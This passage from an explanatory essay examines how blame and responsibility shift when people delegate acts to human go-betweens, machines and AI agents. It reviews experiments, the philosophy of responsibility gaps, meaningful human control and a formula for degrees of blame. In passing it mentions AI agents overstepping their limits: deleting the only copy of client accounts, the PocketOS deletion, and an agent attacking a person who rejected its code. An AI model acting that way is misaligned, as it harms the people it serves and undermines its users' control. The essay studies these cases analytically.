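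The experiment found no difference in binding between commanders and intermediaries. This is surprising, because only the commander made a decision, but it does not prove that the two felt the same. In a related brain-imaging experiment, areas associated with empathy were less active in commanders and intermediaries than in people who delivered the shock directly. Together, the two experiments suggest that distance from the act may dull people's reactions even when they made the choice themselves.

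### Does intentional binding measure agency?

Several experiments suggest that binding occurs without intention. Marc Buehner showed in 2012 that an interval also seems shorter when people watch a machine press the key and cause the effect. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues had participants press a button in virtual reality and later watch a replay of their hand movement while keeping still. Binding was equally strong in both cases. People may perceive any two events as closer together in time when they take one to be the cause of the other.

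If so, weaker binding under automation could mean only that the link between a command and its result was less obvious. Comparing binding with people's direct ratings of control does not settle the matter. Berberian and colleagues found that the two changed together across the autopilot settings, but John Dewey and Günther Knoblich found no correlation between them in a 2014 comparison of several measures. The ratings are the better evidence that people feel less in control when they use automation, because people are reporting that feeling directly, while binding may measure something else.

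No one has firmly connected this feeling to the cheating either. Köbis and colleagues asked their participants about control, guilt and responsibility after each experiment and found no clear pattern in the answers. A person may turn the dial to profit because she feels less like the author of the lie, because nobody has called it a lie, or because she thinks the experimenters don't mind.

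## Whom do observers blame when there is a go-between?

Some experiments let a victim or an onlooker punish participants, unlike those in which participants set a dial to profit. Researchers can then measure how much less blame people receive when they use a go-between. Most of the go-betweens in these experiments have been human.

### Handing over an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair split that gave A and player B nine points each and the two receivers one each. A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to make it.

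One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven from the other players. Receivers stated in advance how many points they would take in each case. The main version had 144 participants, and another, in which A could leave the choice to a computerised die instead of to B, had 132.

| What happened | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
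| A let B choose, and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A let B choose, and B chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| A let the die choose, and it came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Leaving the choice to B spared A more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair split. Delegating also earned A the most after punishment, an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Many players seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish and 17% when they could not. When another group played the game ten times, the receivers did not learn to punish A more.

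Bartling and Fischbacher propose that receivers blame each player according to how much that player's choice raised the probability of the unfair split. In the main version, 17% of the A players chose the unfair split and 56% delegated the choice to B players, 40% of whom chose unfairly. The probability of an unfair split before anyone moved was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39%. Delegating raised it to 40%, and an unfair choice by B then raised it to 100%. On this measure A bears at most 2% of the responsibility, yet A lost a quarter of the points that receivers took from the two players. Receivers may have expected B to be unfair more often than B was, or resented A for passing up the chance to be fair.

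The die came up unfair 40% of the time, so A ran the same risk with the die as with B. But receivers took more than twice as much from A after an unfair roll as after an unfair choice by B. The seven-point limit probably explains part of this. A receiver who took all seven points from B had none left to take from A, whereas after a roll of the die only A had done anything to deserve punishment.

### When the go-between has no real choice

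*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) avoided that problem by letting an onlooker punish only the first player. The 64 participants took turns in every role. The first player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to an intermediary. The intermediary had no say in the sale or the price, and she kept whatever remained of the $10 after the price and any money she gave the poorer player. If the first player charged $10, nothing was left for the poorer player.

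Onlookers took an average of $5.22 from first players who kept the $10 directly and $4.30, or 18% less, from those who got it by selling. The gap shrank as the first player's profit fell, and disappeared when the profit was $7. Coffman concludes that people judge an act more by the fairness of its direct consequences than by its overall fairness.

The word "sell" might have made the indirect route sound like ordinary business, so Coffman ran another version with 24 people. In this version, the first player either took the $10 from the poorer player directly or made the intermediary take it and hand it over. Onlookers again punished the indirect route less, at $6.38 compared with $7.67 for the direct route. In another game about taking money, though, using a third party made no significant difference.

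Oexl and Grossman (2013) let an intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. When the first player acted through the intermediary instead of choosing directly, the first player received less punishment and the intermediary received more. The intermediary received no extra punishment if she could only start a random draw between the two outcomes. Observers therefore seem to respond to the act of choosing, even when no available choice could have helped the victim. A manager who orders a deputy to dismiss one of two blameless employees might likewise escape some of the blame, because the deputy picks which one.

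*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests why observers blame people who carry out a decision. It points out that these people think about where, when and how to do it, and know what they are trying to achieve even if they do not know why. Observers can therefore hold some of these thoughts and decisions against them.

Using a go-between reduced punishment by 69% in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, where the go-between could have been fair, and by 18% in Coffman's, where the go-between could do nothing. The games differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that a go-between's freedom to choose matters more than the mere presence of one.

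### Judging one case or two

Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) based a story in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* on a real case. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the price so much that some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100. In one version of the story, a company raises the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In the other, it sells the drug to a smaller company, which charges $15.

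The first experiment had 150 participants. Those who read only one version rated the first company's conduct from 1 to 10, where 10 was the most unethical. Raising the price scored 6.85 and selling the drug scored 5.05, although patients paid more after the sale. Those who read both versions judged the sale worse. Stories about toxic waste and air pollution produced the same reversal.

The sale also did more harm, so the reversal does not show what people think of indirectness itself. Paharia and colleagues therefore set the final price at $9 in every version and varied what the first company knew and controlled. Each of 518 Kentucky residents read one version, and 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, read all four.

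| What the first company did | Average rating from people who read one version | Average rating from people who read all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Did the same, knowing what the buyer would charge | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired another company to sell the drug at $9 under its own name | 6.62 | 5.76 |

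Among people who read one version, a simple sale lowered the rating by 1.6 points, about half a standard deviation. Half of that reduction remained even when the second company was a contractor with no say over the price. Among people who read all four versions, the reduction disappeared when the first company knew or controlled what would happen. They still judged the first company less harshly for the simple sale, where it might not have known.

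A person who reads only about the sale has nothing to compare it with and may not ask why the company sold. Next to the direct version, the sale looks like another way to get the same price rise. A further experiment with 142 people supports this explanation. Participants who first considered whether the company had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity rated its conduct at 5.42 on average, while those who gave their rating before considering that motive averaged 4.40. The direct price rise scored 6.36, so thinking about the motive removed about half of the difference between the ratings for the sale and the direct price rise.

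People who see direct and indirect cases together may still judge the indirect ones less harshly. Coffman's onlookers each decided on punishments for 27 outcomes of both kinds, and they punished the indirect ones less. But nothing prompted them to pick out the matching pairs from a long list, whereas Paharia and colleagues' participants compared four nearly identical stories. People who rate such similar stories together may also adjust their answers to look consistent. Outside the laboratory, most people hear about one scandal at a time, so they probably judge it much as the Kentucky residents did.

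### Does the length of the chain matter?

Apart from the die, the go-betweens in these experiments are people or firms, which can share the blame. A chain of purely mechanical steps might also soften people's judgements, just by putting more distance between an act and its result. In *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, Engelmann and Waldmann tested this in three experiments with 1,302 participants in total. They varied the number of steps between an action and a harm, and how reliably each step led to the next.

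Participants judged people more leniently when the causal chain from act to harm was longer or had weaker links, mainly because the harm then seemed harder to foresee. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, a thesis on the same question, explains that the connection between an act and its outcome can seem weaker when it runs through a chain than when it is direct.

Such leniency can be reasonable. If each link works 90% of the time, a harm one link away has a 90% chance of happening, but a harm four links away has only a 66% chance, so a person who starts the longer chain takes a smaller risk with somebody else's welfare. When Engelmann and Waldmann controlled for factors that earlier studies had mixed up with distance, the effects of distance were small. The number of steps therefore seems to have little effect on blame once foresight and probability are equal.

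Research on physical distance suggests the same. Nagel and Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, note that people usually know more about nearby victims, can help them more effectively, and often belong to the same group. Across five experiments that separated distance from such factors, distance itself had no effect on how obliged people felt to help.

By this reasoning, observers should not blame someone less for deleting a colleague's file when her command passed through seven reliable layers of software. They might blame her less if one of the layers was an agent whose behaviour she could not predict.

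Denis Hilton and colleagues found in 2010 that people explaining a series of physical events tended to name the most recent cause, unless an earlier cause was a human action, in which case they tended to name that. If somebody drops a match, dry grass catches fire and a shed burns down, most people would name the person who dropped the match. When two people act in turn, observers tend to name the later one, unless only the earlier one broke a rule.

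An AI agent could fit either pattern. Observers who think of it as a mechanism would blame the person who gave the instruction or the company that built it, while those who think it makes its own decisions might blame only the agent.

### Delegating to a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then decided whether her own answers or a substitute's would determine another person's bonus. For about half of the participants the substitute was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made errors as often as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to 40 units (€4), depending on the participant's choice and whether the answer was right.

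| Substitute and result | Average change in pay if she used her own answers | Average change if she used the substitute's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, wrong answer | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine, wrong answer | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |
| Person, right answer | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.66 |
| Machine, right answer | +23.78 | +27.00 | 3.22 |

Only the 4.43-unit difference, for wrong answers by the machine, was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude from this that delegating to a machine may help people avoid punishment more than delegating to a person does.

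The evidence that observers judge delegating to a machine differently from delegating to a person is thin. A significant result with machines and an insignificant one with people do not show that the two differ, and Feier and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. Participants who used the machine also did better by 3.22 units when its answer was right, so the people who judged them may have approved of using an algorithm. The average change was positive even after a wrong answer, so the "punishment" was mostly a smaller reward. Participants did not seem to see machines as a way to escape blame, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

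Bartling and Fischbacher also used a mechanical go-between, a die, which reduced player A's punishment for an unfair split by about a third. But player A gained from an unfair roll, unlike Feier and colleagues' participants, who gained nothing from a wrong answer.

### Sharing blame with an automated car

When a driver shares control with an automated car, observers have to divide the blame for a crash between a person and a machine, even though the driver has not exactly delegated the driving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role on 100-point scales. For a machine driver, they rated the car or its maker.

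When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants rated the human about 17 points higher on blame than the machine. This was the case in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants.

Observers also blamed the machine less when it shared the driving with a human. With machines in both roles, the average rating was 68. When a human took one of the roles, the machine's rating fell to 57 as main driver and 53 as second driver, although it had made the same mistake. Awad and colleagues link this to the preference for explaining events by human actions, but say the reason remains open.

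With stories made to look like newspaper articles, the gap was 10.7 points out of 100 among 375 people, but only 2.6 points in the last study, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Both studies used the same kind of article, so the wider sample is the most likely reason for the drop. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers err. Such a small gap is weak support for that warning, even though most demographic groups showed a gap in the same direction.

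### Newer experiments on AI

A 2025 experiment, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, used AI as an adviser. Participants could pay to punish people who had acted selfishly. They punished selfish people less if an adviser had recommended selfishness, and more if the adviser had recommended generosity. They considered selfish people more responsible when the advice came from AI than when it came from a human, but did not punish them more.

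Eng and Yam found in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people are willing to punish machines too, but get less sense of justice from it than from punishing a human. Some may then look for a human target. Feier and colleagues report that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

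None of these experiments varied how precisely a person instructed an AI agent, or how much the agent could decide for itself. The closest evidence is the small washing machine study, in which 15 participants held the machine less accountable when the user had dictated the settings. A simple experiment could show observers an agent deleting the same files after either a precise order or a vague one such as "keep storage tidy", but nobody seems to have published one.

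### Why the results differ

Delegating to another person spared the delegator most of the punishment in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, but almost none in Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment. In the game, the delegate, player B, deliberately took the larger share, and receivers could punish B. In the puzzle experiment, the substitute only got an answer wrong, and nobody could punish the substitute. A go-between probably draws the most blame away from the delegator when it has done something blameworthy and can be punished. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files may look blameworthy, but the victim cannot punish it.

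Using a go-between can also lead to harsher punishment. In an experiment in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair decision. Recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced it and there was room to shift blame. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons, who had no say in the decision but some freedom over the wording, delivered the news.

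In Awad and colleagues' study, drivers received more blame than their cars. In Feier and colleagues' study, participants earned more after a wrong answer from the machine than after one of their own. These findings are compatible because the first compares a person with a machine, while the second compares a person who used a machine with one who did the work herself. Someone could get most of the blame for what her AI agent did and still get less blame than if she had done it herself.

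What participants are asked to judge also matters. In the 2025 advice experiment, their ratings of responsibility differed between AI and human advisers, but their punishments did not. A driver's higher blame score in a survey may therefore be weak evidence of how much a jury would make her pay.

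## Can an outcome that nobody intended be somebody's moral responsibility?

Experiments on blame show how people react to a go-between, but people can blame the wrong person. The experiments therefore don't settle whether anyone deserves blame, which is harder to decide when nobody wanted the outcome. Suppose again that the weekly "keep storage tidy" task deletes the only copy of a client's accounts. The instructor wanted a tidy disk, and the agent's developer wanted a useful product.

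A harm can be someone's fault even if she didn't intend it. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message is to blame because she could have foreseen the danger and put the phone away. Some philosophers argue that this kind of blame doesn't apply when a machine makes its own choices, because nobody could have foreseen or prevented what it did.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the argument about machines that learn. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow made a similar one about autonomous weapons and explained why blaming the machine would not help. Their combined argument is as follows.

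1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they operate, or choose their own actions, so nobody can predict or control exactly what they will do.
3. Therefore neither the maker nor the user is responsible for what such a machine does.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
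5. There are no other candidates, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias begins with the usual rule that a user who follows the manual is responsible for the results, and the maker is responsible if the machine does not work as specified. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. However, a machine that learns can work as specified and still do something that neither the maker nor the user could predict.

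He gives two versions of an accident on Mars. In one, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. In the other, the vehicle steers itself. It stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, then uses these records to judge similar ground later. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician can reply that she gave no such command, and the programmer that the program was sound and the vehicle relied on data it had collected on Mars.

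Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as an artillery officer does when she fires shells that may land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of his day, but he thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander would then have to answer for a decision she did not control. The aircraft could not be punished either, since punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too freely for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be fully responsible.

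An AI agent that tidies a disk fits the second step quite well, since it interprets its task afresh at each run.

### How much does a person have to foresee?

Somebody can be responsible for what a machine does even if nobody could predict exactly what it would do, because responsibility rarely requires exact prediction. An instructor who tells an agent to remove clutter cannot know that it will delete a particular spreadsheet on 14 June, but she can easily foresee that it may remove something that somebody needs. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) gives the example of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. If a person knows that the equipment is dangerous and that she can't predict what it will do, and uses it anyway, she can be responsible for the harm it does.

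This is why many philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she could have chosen not to drink before driving. Likewise, the instructor was asleep when the agent deleted the accounts but awake when she set up the task.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a strong version of this reply from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Suppose hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why handing over the choice should change that. Danaher disagrees, arguing that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the result is bad, as when two parties sensibly agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute.

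A more general objection is that the harm may have been just as unforeseeable when the person delegated the task. The drunk driver knew what alcohol does, but the person behind the MJ Rathbun agent could say that nobody had heard of an agent attacking someone for rejecting its code. Tracing works only if the earlier decision already carried a foreseeable risk of roughly the harm that occurred. The instruction "Keep storage tidy" meets this test when the agent deletes a valuable file. It probably would not if the agent freed up space by sending the accounts to a stranger, though anyone who gave the instruction after reports of such behaviour would lose that excuse. Such gaps in responsibility should therefore shrink as people learn what agents do, unless new agents behave in unexpected ways faster than people can learn about them.

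People can also have a duty to look for risks they haven't noticed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss pilots whose aircraft can steer themselves away from a collision. Before using such a system, a pilot should check that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later can't prevent a crash, he is responsible because he skipped it. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and the designers have a duty to make his check possible. If he did what he could, they may be responsible.

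By this standard, the hosting company Railway was partly responsible for the PocketOS deletion, because the way it issued tokens made the risk hard for customers to check. Crane could still have foreseen that an agent with access to his files might misuse something it found there.

Another proposal is that somebody accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An office manager could similarly promise to answer for everything the storage agent deletes. Her promise would make her accountable for any loss, but it is less clear that blaming her would be fitting if she had taken every reasonable precaution.

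### The instructor as supervisor

Nyholm thinks the argument for a gap rests on a mistaken description of what these machines do. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows traffic rules, so he accepts that it is a limited kind of agent. But it does not choose where to go, and people supervise it and can stop it, take over or change its software. He therefore treats the journey as a joint action in which the human is in charge.

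His main comparison is with an adult and a child who rob a bank. The adult has the idea and watches over the robbery, ready to give orders, while the child holds the gun and does most of the work. The child is too young to bear responsibility, but the adult is clearly responsible because he started the robbery and supervised it.

The comparison shows that one party can do most of the work while another bears most of the responsibility. But the adult wanted the robbery, whereas the instructor did not want to lose the accounts. A closer case would be a parent who tells a child to rake the leaves (an example Nyholm uses for another purpose) and finds that the child has also pulled up a neighbour's flowers. Whether the parent is to blame depends on how likely this was and whether she should have been watching. Others should examine a supervisor's conduct, but they still have to find a fault in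 it before they blame the supervisor.

Nyholm suggests finding that person by asking questions such as who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. With the fixed rule to delete files older than 90 days, the answer to all four is the instructor. With "keep storage tidy", she can stop the agent and it is meant to follow her preferences, but its developer probably understands it better, and nobody is observing it on a Sunday night. Nyholm notices the same division with cars that a company keeps updating after selling them, where the owner sets the destination and the company determines how the car gets there. He leaves open how they should share the responsibility, and accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine altogether.

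De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about gaps remain justified when several people are involved but not working together in any obvious sense. Unlike members of an army, who share a chain of command, the instructor and the agent's developer have probably never met.

### Many hands

There can be nobody to blame even if every machine involved is predictable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. So many public officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes how hard it can be to link one person directly to a harm in a technological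 society.

Different people contributed to Knight Capital's trading loss over nine years, so it was a case of many hands, even though the software made no choices of its own. Predicting software better is a separate task from finding the people responsible. Even if an agent were perfectly predictable, a dozen people could have contributed to what it did. Someone who built and used an agent alone could still be surprised by it.

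One response is to blame the group. A paper that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises rejects this for the people who develop an AI system, because the designers, engineers, data scientists and managers have only their work on the same machine in common. The objection seems right for firms that have never dealt with each other, but less convincing for the staff of one company, who share procedures and can agree to change them.

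Kiener (2024) argues instead that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. One person's responsibility need not reduce another's. If the instructor carelessly failed to exclude the client folder and the developer carelessly shipped an agent that ignores folder names, each made a mistake that could be enough on its own to justify blame, and neither mistake excuses the other. The difficulty remains when each contributor did something too small to deserve much blame, or did nothing wrong at all.

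### Denying the gap, or welcoming it

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if responsibility traces to a human, there is no gap. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target either, it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap.

This works well for Matthias's remote-controlled vehicle, which fell into a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody feels that a culprit is missing, and the same could be true of a disk that fails without warning. It works less well for Sparrow's bomber, because Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires someone to be answerable for each decision to kill. He concludes that an arrangement that typically leaves nobody answerable is itself wrong, and that armies therefore should not use such weapons.

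Sparrow's conclusion also partly supports those who trace responsibility back. If sending such a weapon into battle is wrong, the person who sends it does wrong, and others can blame her for it. The remaining dispute is whether blame for taking the risk is enough, or whether somebody must also be responsible for the particular deaths. For lost accounts, blaming the instructor for a careless set-up seems enough. But a dead soldier's relatives could reasonably want to know who chose to kill him and why, and a commander who took a risk months earlier cannot tell them.

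Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some are welcome because of tragic choices, in which moral demands conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whatever she does. People may pretend that such a choice was easy, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it to another person only moves the burden, while a machine can make the choice without suffering. Using a machine relieves people of the burden only if they don't then look for a human to blame, so Danaher argues that they should sometimes accept the gap.

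He limits this to reliable systems and truly tragic choices. He also considers the objection that companies could use the argument to hide their part in a harm, for example by pointing to a complex algorithm that they built and profit from. He answers that people should discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. This safeguard is sensible, but it relies on organisations that would often prefer to classify their choices as tragic, and it means that somebody has to answer for the classification.

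Little of this applies to the storage task, because keeping the accounts would have used only a little disk space and there was no serious moral demand to delete them. A better example would be an agent that has to decide which of two patients' scans to process first.

### Meaningful human control

If control is a condition of responsibility, designers need to know what sort of control is enough. Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons widely adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. A person's presence is not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that a supervisor may be ineffective if the system works much faster than any human can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose that a system must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

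Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was tracking snow rather than the animals, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a system can improve without ever responding perfectly.

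Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone meaning harm. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

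They write that tracking can hold "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" separate a person from the effects. So the number of layers does not by itself prevent tracking, provided each layer passes on what matters. Discretion can help or hinder tracking, as the two versions of the weekly file task show.

The rule to delete everything older than 90 days tracks the instructor's reason poorly if she wants to remove only what nobody needs. The rule responds to age, much as the photo software responded to snow, so it would delete the only copy of the accounts once that copy was more than 90 days old. If she wants everything older than 90 days gone, the same rule tracks her reason very well. In both cases the rule does well on tracing, because she can understand everything it will do and could hardly deny that it is hers.

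The loosely worded task could do better on tracking, because an agent can open an old spreadsheet, recognise the only copy of a client's accounts and leave it alone. Whether it will has to be tested, and most products failed the clean-up test by Qu and colleagues. The agent may also fail on tracing, for the same reason as the weapon. Its developer knows how often it misjudges files but may expect users to keep backups. The instructor knows she will have to face the client but thinks the agent is more careful than it is.

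Giving an agent less discretion can therefore improve tracing and worsen tracking. One way to have both is to change the agent's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians. The instructor could similarly limit the task to a folder that everyone in the office knows is disposable. Even the crude 90-day rule would then track her reasons, because nothing in it would matter to her.

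### Measuring responsibility and blame

Two computer scientists have tried to put numbers on the difference between contributing to an outcome and being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), start from a model of which events depend on which others. Roughly speaking, a person's action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on it, either as things stand or after some changes to what else happened. Her degree of responsibility is

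1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on her action alone. If her action is not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

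The same calculation applies to chains of instructions and to approvals.

| Case | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Three links pass on an instruction, and all are necessary | 0 | 1 for each link |
| 300 links pass on an instruction, and all are necessary | 0 | 1 for each link |
| Two people approve a deletion, and both approvals were necessary | 0 | 1 for each person |
| Two people approve a deletion, and either approval was enough | 1 | 1/2 for each person |

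If every link in a chain is necessary, removing any one of them prevents the outcome without any other change. This is true however long the chain is, and the links' degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1. This fits Kiener's idea of an abundance of responsibility better than the idea that people divide a fixed amount.

An approver's degree of responsibility depends on how many approvals there were beyond those needed. If m people all approve and r approvals would have been enough, then k is m − r and each person's degree is 1/(m − r + 1). If ten people approve and one approval would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/10. Timing can also matter. If the first approval had triggered the deletion before the second arrived, the second person would not have been a cause.

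Blame depends on what the person believed before she acted. Chockler and Halpern define it as her expected degree of responsibility. For each situation she considered possible, they multiply its probability by the degree of responsibility she would have in it, then add up the results. They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each believed he had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

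Now suppose the instructor thought there was a 5% chance that "keep storage tidy" would destroy the client's accounts. If that happens, her instruction was necessary for the loss, so her degree of responsibility is 1. In the other 95% of cases there is no loss for her to be responsible for. Her degree of blame is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

Her degree of blame stays at 0.05 after the accounts are gone, because the measure uses what she believed beforehand. An approver who gave the same 5% estimate and knew that a colleague's approval would have been enough would have half that degree of blame, 0.025.

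On this measure, a long chain reduces the instructor's blame only if she believes that the extra links make the harm less likely. If she types a command to delete the accounts, and knows that the seven ordinary layers of software beneath it are reliable, her degree of blame is almost 1. If she instead instructs a single agent that she believes has a 5% chance of deleting them, her degree of blame is 0.05, because she thinks the deletion is less likely.

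Scheduling a task to repeat can greatly increase a person's degree of blame, because the cumulative risk grows with each run. If she thinks each weekly run has an independent 5% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, and she plans to leave the task running for a year, her degree of blame for a loss during that year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 0.93.

### What the measure leaves out

The formula has no separate term for discretion. It assigns 1 to both a disk driver that could not have done otherwise and the agent that chose which files to delete, because both were necessary for the outcome. The agent's discretion affects the instructor's blame only by changing how likely she thought the harm was. Someone who believes that an agent's choice transfers some of the instructor's responsibility to the agent needs a separate argument.

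Lawyers have debated a similar question about people. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe someone who throws a lit cigarette near a forest and a second person who deliberately pours oil on the fire just as it is dying. They hold that only the second person caused the forest fire. For Chockler and Halpern, whether the first person also caused it depends on whether the second would have started a fire anyway. By their reasoning, if an agent would have done nothing without an instruction, the person who gave the instruction is still a cause of what the agent did, however freely the agent chose. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern later considered a more refined account of causes that includes how normal or typical events are. This account could give more weight to an agent's unusual step than to a routine instruction.

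Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their measure. An instructor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent will destroy the accounts, and secretly hopes it will, gets the same score of 0.05 as one who would be horrified. A person who takes a 5% risk to save a life also gets the same score as one who takes it to save a few gigabytes. Most people would judge the two people in each pair very differently. The score is therefore best read as a measure of how far the person could foresee causing the harm. A full moral judgement would also have to consider why she went ahead and what else she could have done.

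The measure also does not by itself account for a duty to find out. Judged on her actual beliefs, an instructor who never considered that the agent might delete the accounts gets 0, the same as an innocent one. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His blame for the patient's death is 0 given what he believed. But if the danger was well documented and he should have checked, a lawyer could argue for using the beliefs he would have had after checking, which make his blame high.

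The formula works with either set of beliefs, and people have to argue about which is the right one. Suppose published tests put the chance of such a deletion at 30%. We can reasonably expect an office manager who uses an agent on client records to look for such tests, so her figure would be 0.30 even if she had guessed 0.05. It would be harsh to expect the same of someone using an agent to tidy her holiday photographs. In either case, a developer who ran the tests and didn't disclose the results cannot claim not to have known the risk.

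## Who is legally liable when software acts on an instruction?

Liability does not always depend on blame. An instructor who saw only a 5% risk to a client's accounts may deserve little blame for losing them, but the client will still want compensation. Liability also depends heavily on the type of claim. Disputes over something software bought are usually about whether a contract binds the person who was using it, while disputes over something it destroyed are about who pays for the loss.

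The weekly "keep storage tidy" task could lead to either dispute. The agent might buy a larger cloud storage plan when it runs short of space, or it might delete the only copy of the accounts.

### Contracts that software makes

In most of the United States, the instructor could not escape the storage contract just by showing that she never saw it. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA's main rule on automated deals, which appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

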